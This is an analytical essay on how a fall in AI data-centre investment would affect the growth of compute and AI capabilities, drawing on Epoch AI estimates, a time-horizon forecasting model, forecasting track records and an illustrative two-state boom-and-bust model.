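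How quickly companies retire servers could make a large difference to how long a surplus lasts. If demand stays flat, companies that have 150 servers and need 100 would clear the surplus in just under two years by retiring a fifth of their servers each year, but would take about three years if they retired only an eighth.

He also warned that equipment can keep arriving after demand falls short of expectations, since companies often finish projects they have started. If another 30 servers are already on order, the surplus lasts about two and a half years at the faster retirement rate and almost four and a half at the slower one. This could happen to the hyperscalers because they have made purchase commitments.

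Better software could reduce the need for new chips, as better transmitting equipment reduced the need for new fibre. If a new technique lets each chip answer twice as many requests, demand can double without requiring any more chips. Lower prices might attract enough new users to offset this, but that did not happen quickly with long-haul fibre.

New chips may also be worth buying during a surplus. Companies will replace equipment that still works if new chips do the same work with much less electricity, or if power is scarce and old chips take up space that better ones could use. Ferguson expected competition to stop firms from delaying such purchases for long, and spending on computers did start to recover in 2002. Chips are more like those computers than like fibre, so a surplus of them should clear in years rather than a decade. But it could easily last twice as long as their accounting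 lives suggest if owners keep old chips running and suppliers keep delivering new ones.

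## What a fall in spending would do to compute and AI capabilities

When companies spend less on data centres, they buy fewer new chips, but the old ones keep running. The supply of compute can therefore keep growing during a bust, but it would grow more slowly, and AI developers would have less compute for training models and running experiments than they had planned. How much that would slow AI progress depends largely on whether AI systems can take over enough of the research to make up for the missing hardware.

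### How much compute there is

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses chip sales to estimate the world's compute. It estimates that chip-makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. Fewer were running, because companies take time to install them. About 16 million were in use if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

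Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Meanwhile, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter.

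Cumulative sales of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Chip-makers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so the total a year later was probably around 31 million. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew more, by 4.6 times, because newer chips do this work better than their arithmetic speed suggests.

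Epoch AI does not subtract scrapped chips from its estimate of total compute. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that this makes little difference while sales grow so fast, because most of the world's compute is less than two years old. The omission would matter more after a few years of weak sales.

### Why compute can grow in a bust

Suppose installed compute is 100. Companies added 60 last year and will retire 10 this year. These proportions are realistic, since growth of 2.6-fold means that about 62 of every 100 units arrived in the past year. Next year's stock is

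100 + 60 × (change in spending) × (change in compute per dollar) − 10

If additions grow 2.5-fold as usual, from 60 to 150, the stock reaches 240. If spending halves and each dollar buys 40% more compute, additions are 60 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 42, and the stock reaches 132. The table uses the same 40% gain in compute per dollar for other changes in spending.

| Spending on new compute | Additions | Stock after one year |
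|---|---|---|
| On trend | 150 | 240 |
| Up 44% | 121 | 211 |
| Unchanged | 84 | 174 |
| Down 25% | 63 | 153 |
| Down 50% | 42 | 132 |
| Down 88% | 10 | 100 |

If spending fell by a quarter, which counts as a bust, companies would still add slightly more compute than the year before. Spending would have to fall by 88% before the total stock of compute stopped growing.

The 40% is a guess, but the first-year result does not depend on it much. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate halved spending would still lift the stock to 129. Component prices could also move the figure either way. They rose steeply in 2026, but in a bust, suppliers with unsold memory chips would probably have to cut their prices.

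On trend, additions to the stock of compute grow 2.5-fold a year. Even with each dollar buying 40% more compute each year, spending has to rise 79% a year to keep that up. Wachter and Wachter expect the five hyperscalers to raise spending by 44% in 2027, which would bring the stock to 211, below the trend's 240. Part of the gap between 240 and 132 would therefore appear even without a bust.

The gap widens if spending stays low. If spending stayed at half its old level and retirements at 10 a year, the stock would reach 181 after two years, compared with 605 on the earlier trend. Companies would need almost three years to reach the 240 they had expected after one, and more than five to reach the 605 they had expected after two. These longer-run figures assume that chips keep improving every year even though chip-makers earn much less. If a dollar bought no more compute than before, the stock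 would be only 140 after two years.

### From a chip order to a better model

A collapse in expectations would take a while to affect AI models. Existing orders could sustain spending for about a year. Chips then take up to two quarters to go from sale to use, though the neocloud CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. Developers then need months more to run experiments and train a model. If investors lost faith at the start of 2027, growth in installed compute might not slow much until 2028, and the best models might not show the effect until late that year.

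The leading developers' compute also doesn't have to grow at the same rate as the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these central estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

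That adds up to 6.1 million, between 40% and 50% of the compute then running. If the five held 40 of the 100 units in the example and raised their share to 60% while the total grew to 132, their compute would roughly double, to 79. Doubling would be a sharp slowdown for OpenAI, which quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025.

Whether AI developers could afford a larger share depends on what caused the bust. If the hyperscalers had built too much, rents would fall, and a developer whose budget shrank by 30% while rents fell by 40% could rent 17% more compute. If investors had stopped funding AI altogether, developers' budgets might shrink faster than rents. Lower rents would also be less help to OpenAI, which reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It would keep the chips it has, presumably at the old price.

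Even if spending holds up, the developers can't keep expanding indefinitely by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that use 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would reach about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only about as fast as the chip industry does.

### Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast

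In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the most direct attempt to predict how slower growth in compute would affect AI capabilities. They measure capability by "time horizon", a metric from the evaluation group METR. An AI agent with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

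Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A, so that better algorithms work like extra compute:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which use compute E, and new ideas may get harder to find as algorithms get better:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

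If experimental compute keeps growing at a steady rate, algorithms end up improving at λ/β times that rate. More compute therefore helps twice, through larger training runs and through more experiments. When a company's training and experimental compute grow together, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ measures how much extra training compute lengthens the time horizon when algorithms stay the same. Because time horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. Growth in time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute, and halving one halves the other. (Halving means halving the exponential rate, so that something that used to quadruple every year now doubles.)

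Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, training with ten times the compute and the same algorithms makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If the developer also has ten times the compute for experiments, the time horizon eventually becomes nearly eight times as long.

In the stock example, growth from 100 to 132 in the bust is about a third of the exponential rate of growth from 100 to 240 on the trend. If the time horizon doubles every seven months on the trend, it would double every 22 months in the bust.

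### The test on two families of models

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each company trained the models in its family with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

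A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after correcting for models whose size did not suit the amount of training data. But the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers also inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and they do not regard evidence from only two model families as decisive.

The test also covers only the first equation. Comparing models with the same algorithms can show that bigger training runs help, but it can't show that algorithms would improve more slowly if researchers had less compute. That second claim rests on compute and time horizon having grown together for six years. Research staff, data and investment also grew in those years, and compute growth never slowed enough for anyone to see the effect on AI.

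### How long the delays could be

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's plans for compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In those plans, growth slows from about 2028. The researchers assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–30 rate after 2030.

In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown starts.

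The delays would be much longer if each extra unit of compute helps less as models grow, as the flattening for the largest models suggests. A one-week time horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

OpenAI was planning for its compute to keep growing throughout, so none of this is a forecast of a bust. A bust would slow compute growth sooner and more sharply. But if it ended within two or three years, companies could make up some of the lost growth, whereas Whitfill and colleagues assume that growth stays slow indefinitely.

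### Faster progress in 2026

AI capabilities seem to have improved faster in 2026, although sales of new computing power kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. If growth in capabilities were proportional to growth in compute, the pace of improvement should have stayed steady. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 174 on an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. That was above the earlier trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point.

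OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph of how well models predict text during pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the graph as showing "remarkable acceleration over the past year or so".

The largest training runs do not appear to have driven this. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations. The previous record in Epoch AI's data was about 5 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025. The record less than doubled in 14 months, after frontier training runs had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But about half of notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so companies may have done larger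 runs that outsiders can't measure.

Whitfill and colleagues' model could still hold despite this, because it depends on a developer's total research compute rather than its largest training run, and the leading developers have expanded faster than the industry. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Alternatively, AI may have begun to speed up its own development, in which case AI capabilities are already becoming less dependent on hardware.

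### Can AI researchers replace hardware?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems make better AI systems on a fixed stock of chips. The assumption was a convenient simplification in 2025, but it is now the most doubtful part of the model because AI does a growing share of the research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

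An appendix to the paper models progress as depending on researchers' labour as well as compute. It cites an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of time horizon by about 45%, instead of the 50% found when only compute counts. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that including labour changes the result little.

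It changes little only because human staff grow slowly. If AI multiplies the labour, the formula gives very different results. The table applies the formula to the example in which compute grows from 100 to 132 instead of 240.

| Research labour, human and AI | Growth in time horizon compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| Falls by a quarter a year | 13% |
| Stays the same | 25% |
| Grows 1.6-fold a year, as before | 46% |
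| Grows 5.5-fold a year | 100% |

If AI systems made the effective number of researchers grow 5.5-fold every year, progress would not slow. No company could hire nearly that fast, but the number of copies of an AI model might be able to grow at that rate.

The formula probably makes this look too easy, because it lets labour substitute for compute without limit. AI systems doing research still need chips, both to run on and to test their ideas. OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for training the models it released. Adding researchers mostly lengthens the queue for chips if every idea needs a large training run to test it, but the queue matters less if researchers can test ideas on small models or choose better ideas to begin with. Nobody has established how often each is true.

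In a bust, developers that cannot raise money may also have to dismiss human researchers just when compute stops growing, which is why the first row of the table is so low. Automation might then matter more, since companies would have a stronger reason to use AI in place of people they could no longer pay.

### Moving compute from customers to research

Developers could also shift some of the compute they already have from answering users' requests to research and training. OpenAI used about half of its compute for each in 2025. Raising the research and training share from a half to three quarters would give researchers 50% more compute.

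This would help only once. For a company whose compute had been quadrupling every year, a 50% increase equals about three and a half months of growth. Even if OpenAI stopped serving customers, it would gain only six months of growth.

The cost of using chips for research depends on customer demand. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. While that lasts, a developer that moves chips from customers to research loses revenue it needs to pay its bills. In a bust that began with weak demand, many of those chips would be idle anyway, and researchers could use them for little more than the price of the electricity.

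A company can move compute within its research budget too. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes a tenth of that budget. A developer could then triple its training compute by raising the share to three tenths, but it would have to give up about a fifth of its experiments. The next model might be as good as planned, but algorithms would improve more slowly afterwards. People who judged a bust by the best models released in its first year could therefore underestimate the damage.

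### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

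The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

A shortage of compute could affect AI more than this estimate implies, because Anthropic did not give up any chips. Its researchers could carry on with other work for the six weeks and use what they learned in the later run. A bust would leave a developer with less compute than it had planned for all its work, possibly for years. The estimate also comes from a simulation, so it depends on the group's assumptions about how AI research works.

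Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. If it did so throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects the full automation of that research to arrive about two weeks later. The milestones are not quite the same, but a two-week wait for better AI researchers appears to delay progress more than a six-week wait for one training run. This fits the view that AI labour is becoming important. But Lifland's group also favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research to slow progress, so it presumably thinks that hardware still matters.

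### From capabilities back to investment

Slower progress could in turn make investors expect less from data centres. The opposite happened in early 2026, when demand for AI that writes code and carries out long tasks grew very quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. In April it signed large new agreements for compute with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. It also agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably caused a rise of about 30% in the price of renting chips.

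In this case, better models led to higher revenue and new contracts within months, and may have helped persuade the hyperscalers to raise their spending plans for the year.

In a bust the same link could deepen the fall. Less compute would mean smaller improvements in models, so customers would have less reason to spend more and builders would lower their forecasts again. Delays would weaken this effect at first, because compute ordered before the bust would still be arriving. Models could improve quickly for a year or more after investors had lost confidence. If, as Keynes thought, people give too much weight to current results, a run of impressive models might restore confidence before the shortage of new chips had any visible effect.

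But better AI can make data centres look less valuable. Investors sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 because DeepSeek's model seemed to need fewer chips. Rapid progress can also lead to limits on AI development. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. If governments respond with strict limits on training, the models that justified the spending could reduce what the next data centre is expected to earn.

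## Forecasting compute when investors may change their minds

A forecast of compute for 2030 depends heavily on what companies will spend on chips in 2028 and 2029, and no company has published a budget for those years. Forecasters estimate this spending by extending past growth, adding up company plans and orders, inferring what investors believe, or looking at how earlier booms ended. Each method relies on an assumption about expectations and can go wrong when expectations change.

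### Extending the trend

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, defends the simplest forecasting method, which is to assume that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. According to Epoch AI, compute stays on trend only "as long as investment keeps growing". It lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a change of trend, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

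Extrapolating the trend has worked well over one year. Using figures up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers would spend $770 billion in 2026, more than analysts or the companies expected. In December 2025 most forecasts were just over $600 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). By October 2026 the companies planned to spend roughly $800 billion, so Epoch AI's projection was about 4% too low and the analysts' forecasts were about 25% too low. These totals treat leases differently, but counting more leases would only make the analysts' error larger.

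If the same trend continued for four years, spending would grow 70% a year from $770 billion to $6.4 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of current American GDP. Growth has to slow before then, but we can't tell from the trend whether it will slow gradually or collapse.

The trend in compute has already changed once, when yearly growth in newly sold computing power slowed after 2023. Someone who had extended that year's sixfold growth for two more years would have expected sales to grow 36-fold, but they grew about sixfold over those two years.

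The error is worse at a real turning point, because the forecast gets the direction of change wrong. American telecoms carriers raised their capital spending by 21% a year from 1996 to 2000. If that growth had continued, they would have spent $173 billion in 2002, but they spent $72 billion.

### Adding up plans and orders

Most analysts start from what companies say they will spend. This works for about a year ahead, because the companies have already ordered much of the equipment. But these analysts will change their forecasts when managers change their plans, and not much sooner. The Next Web (2026), using figures from Reuters, reports that Wall Street's forecast of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

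Forecasts for later years draw on little guidance from companies. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each of the next three years. If spending did level off, newly installed compute would still grow by about 30% a year as chips improved, far below the recent 2.5-fold growth.

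A flat consensus can also hide disagreement. If half the analysts expected $1.8 trillion in 2030 and the other half $600 billion, the average would be $1.2 trillion, which none of them expected. Someone who saw only the average might plan for a plateau when the analysts were divided between a boom and a bust.

Quinn's *Hyperscalers Push Global Data Centre Capex Toward $1.7 Trillion* reports that the research firm Dell'Oro expects worldwide data-centre spending to rise from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 14% a year.

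Chip orders give an earlier view of compute spending than the hyperscalers' own accounts. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter that ends in January 2027, up 12% from $115.8 billion in the previous one, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) points out that the quarter has an extra week. Nvidia is therefore forecasting that its average weekly revenue will grow by only about 4%, after 20% in the quarter before. The slowdown may not happen, since Nvidia has usually beaten its own forecasts.

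The same summary of Nvidia's filing reports that its supply commitments (promises to buy from its own suppliers) rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Nvidia evidently expects to sell much more, but its orders are based on a forecast that could be wrong. In 2001 Cisco, which made much of the internet's equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of surplus stock because it had ordered parts for sales that didn't happen.

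### Inferring beliefs, and counting booms

Wachter and Wachter infer from spending what managers must believe about AI. Others start from share prices or from the prices of options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, and it costs more when traders expect larger price swings. In May 2024, Nvidia's option prices implied yearly swings of about 60%. In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calculated from this figure that the shares had about a 15% chance of falling by more than half within a year.

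This method usefully includes the chance of a crash, but investors pay extra for options that protect them against one, so the odds implied by prices tend to be too high. Nvidia's shares can also halve without any hyperscaler cutting its budget. And prices give little advance warning of a change in opinion, because they move when opinion does. When a reader asked whether options traders already knew about booms and busts, Todd agreed that the risk was probably in the price, but said markets are least efficient at judging big booms and busts in a whole class of assets.

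Counting how past booms ended is useful when everybody is optimistic, because the count doesn't depend on the current mood. But the forecast depends on which booms the forecaster thinks resemble AI. Only one of the six postwar booms in American communications equipment ended in a bust, so a forecaster who chose those would put the chance of a bust at one in six. That is the chance of a bust at some point, not the chance of one in 2027.

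Some forecasters combine methods. For example, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses past growth, supply bottlenecks and announced data-centre projects. Combining them should reduce ordinary errors, but it helps less in predicting a sudden loss of investor confidence. Growth and announcements would both look healthy until confidence fell, and supply bottlenecks only limit construction while companies still want to build.

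### Forecasters have mostly expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts against what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

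The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

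Forecasters underestimated revenue as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Todd's revenue forecast may be too high, and it was the only one of his forecasts that he thought might prove too optimistic. His median was $225 billion for frontier AI by the end of 2026, about twice what Anthropic and OpenAI were together earning in the third quarter. Of his forecasts, this one also matters most for the yield of a data centre, because a company that correctly predicts what AI will be able to do can still lose money if it overestimates how much customers will pay for it.

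In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last or revert. He often forecast something halfway between the two, and he attributes some of his misses to this. If an investment boom may either continue or collapse, a forecaster who splits the difference will probably be wrong whichever happens.

### Early predictions of a crash

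People who predicted an AI crash have so far been wrong or are still waiting for one. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* (2025), Remmelt, a campaigner against the AI companies, offered in April 2025 to bet that the market would crash within a year. He expected a crash within five years, and none came in the first year.

Remmelt then made a bet with Marcus, a trader and forecaster, which they describe in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. If the market crashed by the end of 2026, Marcus would pay $25,000, and otherwise Remmelt would pay $5,000. The bet broke even at a one-in-six chance of a crash. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about one in four and later lowered it to one in eight, while Marcus put it at about 4%.

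Remmelt and Marcus defined a crash as at least two of three events: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter of data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. None came close to happening. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, nearly 13 times the threshold. Early in 2026 a commenter pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned too much for Remmelt to win, and Marcus asked for payment.

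The bet was a poor test of Keynes's theory, because it required sales to collapse. When the two men made it, Nvidia's data-centre revenue could have fallen by three quarters without crossing the threshold. Remmelt himself thought a crash would most plausibly come from a fall in investment, with customers largely keeping their subscriptions. He would still have lost even if hyperscalers had halved their spending.

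A longer-term prediction is still unresolved. In 2024, a commenter on the LessWrong post *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* put the probability at over 80% that, within five years, investment in AI would fall sharply and AI shares would crash. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 28% a year. Two years without a crash would not be surprising at that rate, because it would happen slightly more than half the time.

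Todd's 2024 warning was more modest. He gave Nvidia's shares only a 15% chance of halving over the following year, so the fact that they did not halve is only weak evidence against his forecast. He also advised forecasters to be cautious about assuming that recent growth in investment would continue indefinitely. Anyone who therefore expected slower growth in 2025 and 2026 was wrong, because spending grew faster in both years. Todd later said that shares could crash without investment falling much, though he thought this less likely than before because companies now borrow more and spend a larger share of their revenue.

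Some warnings cannot be scored for accuracy because they give no date or probability. In 2025, for example, The Economist described how an "AI chill" might unfold, with investors lowering their revenue forecasts and weaker start-ups folding, without giving either.

### Why low forecasts don't rule out a bust

A good forecaster who allows for a possible bust will look too pessimistic in every year of the boom. For example, a forecaster might expect 120 units of newly installed compute next year if the boom continues and 42 if it ends, with a 20% chance that it ends. The probability-weighted average is about 104. Actual installations would be 15% above that forecast if the boom continued and 60% below it if the boom ended. Over five years, the forecaster could easily make four small underestimates followed by one large overestimate.

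Economists call this the peso problem. In the early 1970s investors kept pricing in a devaluation of the Mexican peso, which looked like the same mistake every year until Mexico devalued in 1976.

The peso problem does not explain the misses that Todd found. Superforecasters expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, and sensibly allowing for a crash would not produce a gap as wide as 32% against 94%. But the forecasts all covered the same 18 months of the same boom, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens.

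Three good years should still make people somewhat less worried about a bust. Suppose someone in 2023 thought the yearly chance of a bust was equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The chance of three boom years in a row is 73% if the yearly risk is 10%, and 34% if it is 30%. After three such years, the person should consider 10% about twice as likely as 30%, which lowers their estimate of the chance of a bust next year from 20% to about 16%.

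That calculation treats the risk as constant. In Keynes's account, the risk may rise as a boom goes on, because equipment becomes more abundant and more of the forecasts remain untested.

### A forecast with two states

Forecasters can include Keynes's account in a model by assuming that the world is in one of two states, boom or bust, with a chance of switching each year. The economist James Hamilton used a model of this kind in 1989 to describe American recessions. All the numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates of the real chance or size of an AI bust.

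The starting point is the same as in the earlier example of a bust: installed compute of 100, now dated to the end of 2026, with 60 added during the year and 10 retired every year. New additions then depend on the state:

- In a boom year, they are twice the previous year's.
- In the first year of a bust, spending halves but each dollar buys 40% more compute, so additions are 0.7 times the previous year's.
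- If the bust continues, spending stays flat and additions grow by 40%.

Each year of a bust has a one-in-three chance of being followed by a boom. If the bust begins in 2028 and ends in 2030, for example, companies add 120, 84, 118 and 235 units over the four years. After they retire 40 units, the stock at the end of 2030 is about 617, compared with 1,860 if the boom never stops.

There are 16 paths over four years, with two possible states each year. The table weights each path by its probability, using three different chances of a boom turning into a bust.

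| Illustrative yearly chance of a bust starting | Chance of at least one bust by 2030 | Mean compute in 2030 | Median | Tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 1,485 | 1,860 | 546 |
| 20% | 59% | 1,191 | 1,236 | 408 |
| 30% | 76% | 964 | 768 | 358 |

The tenth percentile is a bad but believable outcome, with a one-in-ten chance of compute being that low or lower.

If the yearly chance of a bust is 10%, the boom has a 66% chance of lasting until 2030, so the median forecast is 1,860, the same as if a bust were impossible. A forecaster who published only the median would appear to be extending the trend, despite believing there was a one-in-three chance of a bust. The mean is lower, at 1,485, but none of the 16 paths ends near it, because each ends either at 1,860 or at no more than 1,236.

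At 30%, the median falls below the mean because most paths now include a bust, while the few without one have so much compute that they raise the average. Raising the chance from 10% to 30% cuts the median by 59% but the tenth percentile by only 34%. In this example, someone preparing mainly for a bad outcome needs to know the probability less precisely than someone who wants a central forecast.

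Even the lowest path leaves more than three times as much compute as at the end of 2026. This result depends on the assumed size of the bust and on chips continuing to improve. If spending fell by three quarters in 2027 and stayed at that level, the stock of compute would reach only about 209 in 2030, compared with 358 if spending halved and stayed there.

The example makes spending fall too abruptly. Existing orders would probably keep spending up for some months after confidence fell, so more of the drop from a bust that began in 2027 would come in 2028. Keeping the yearly chance fixed is also too simple, because a company that has to borrow is surely more exposed than one with plenty of cash.

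### Would Keynes accept the probabilities?

Keynes would probably have objected to the probabilities in the first column of the table, because a bust depends on a sudden change of opinion, and he thought nobody could calculate the odds of that kind of event. There has been only one AI boom, so a forecaster who writes 20% has no way to show that 10% or 30% is wrong. The decimal places in the results may make them look more certain than they are.

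Todd's scoring somewhat supports this objection. If over 1,000 researchers seem to have been off by almost three decades on a question about their own field, there is little reason to trust their estimate of when investors will panic.

Forecasters can reply that people who refuse to give a probability still act as if they had one. A company that orders chips for 2029 on the assumption that growth will continue is acting as if the chance of a bust were close to zero. If a forecaster states a 20% chance, others can criticise it, and over many different questions they can check whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. Keynes also recognised that people have to act despite their ignorance.

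The reply is partly right, but forecasting elections and wars correctly does not make someone reliable about the end of an investment boom. Booms are too rare for anyone to build much of a record of forecasting them.

Keynes's earlier work suggests a compromise. *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) argues that people can sometimes say one event is more likely than another without being able to give either a number. Keynes could have agreed that a bust is more likely by 2030 than by March 2027. Forecasters who take this view can try a range of probabilities and rely on the conclusions that hold across it. In the example, compute has at least a one-in-ten chance of ending below a third of its boom level whether the yearly risk is 10% or 30%. The median changes with the risk assumed, so it should carry less weight in a decision.

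### What to watch

Several explanations for the boom predict a fall in spending, so we could not identify the cause from the fall alone. The details, especially the order of events, would be more useful.

| Signal | Points to a collapse in expectations | Points to something else |
|---|---|---|
| Spending forecasts | Companies with and without debt cut future plans together while sales are still growing fast | Cuts that follow slower sales suggest the accelerator; late deliveries suggest shortages |
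| Chip rents | Prices in new five-year contracts fall first | Short-term rents fall first when new supply arrives; rents rise if local bans stop construction |
| Orders | Companies pay penalties to cancel equipment they could have received | Companies keep their orders but accept later delivery |
| Credit spreads | Spreads widen after earnings forecasts fall | Spreads widen first, and the weakest borrowers cut first |
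| Changes in interest rates | Plans barely react to an unexpected rise | Plans fall across the industry although expected sales have not changed |
| A rival's withdrawal | Other companies become more cautious | Other companies spend more to win its customers |

Companies' spending forecasts are the easiest signal to find, but managers choose how to explain them. *The Crossover* (scenarica, 2026) suggests checking the order books for transformers, the electrical equipment that connects a data centre to the grid. If a hyperscaler blames a spending cut on slow deliveries while its suppliers' waiting lists are shrinking, weak demand is the likelier reason.

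Short-term rents are easy to misread because they could fall in 2027 if Nvidia delivered a lot of new chips, even with no loss of confidence in AI. Prices in long contracts are more informative, but companies rarely sign these contracts and often keep the prices private. Cancellations are clearer evidence of lost confidence, since a company that pays to avoid receiving chips must expect very little from them. But cancellations would come late, because a company can first delay buildings or let leases expire.

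Credit has become a more important signal as the hyperscalers have run short of cash. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) recommends watching free cash flow and whether investors keep buying their bonds at the interest rates that safe borrowers pay. Share prices now matter more too. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares in 2026. A low share price could therefore make Alphabet's next data centres more expensive to finance.

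The response to interest rates will be the hardest signal to detect, because the test requires a large, unexpected rate change unrelated to news about AI. The quarter-point rise that traders expect in December 2026 is too small and would not be a surprise.

A forecaster can use these signals to update the chance of a bust in the two-state example. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that broad cuts to spending forecasts happen at the start of 70% of busts but in only 10% of other years. A forecaster who began with a 20% chance of a bust would raise that estimate to about 64% after seeing such cuts. If the companies are watching one another, as in the herding model, the cuts may themselves make a bust more likely, and 64% would then be too low.
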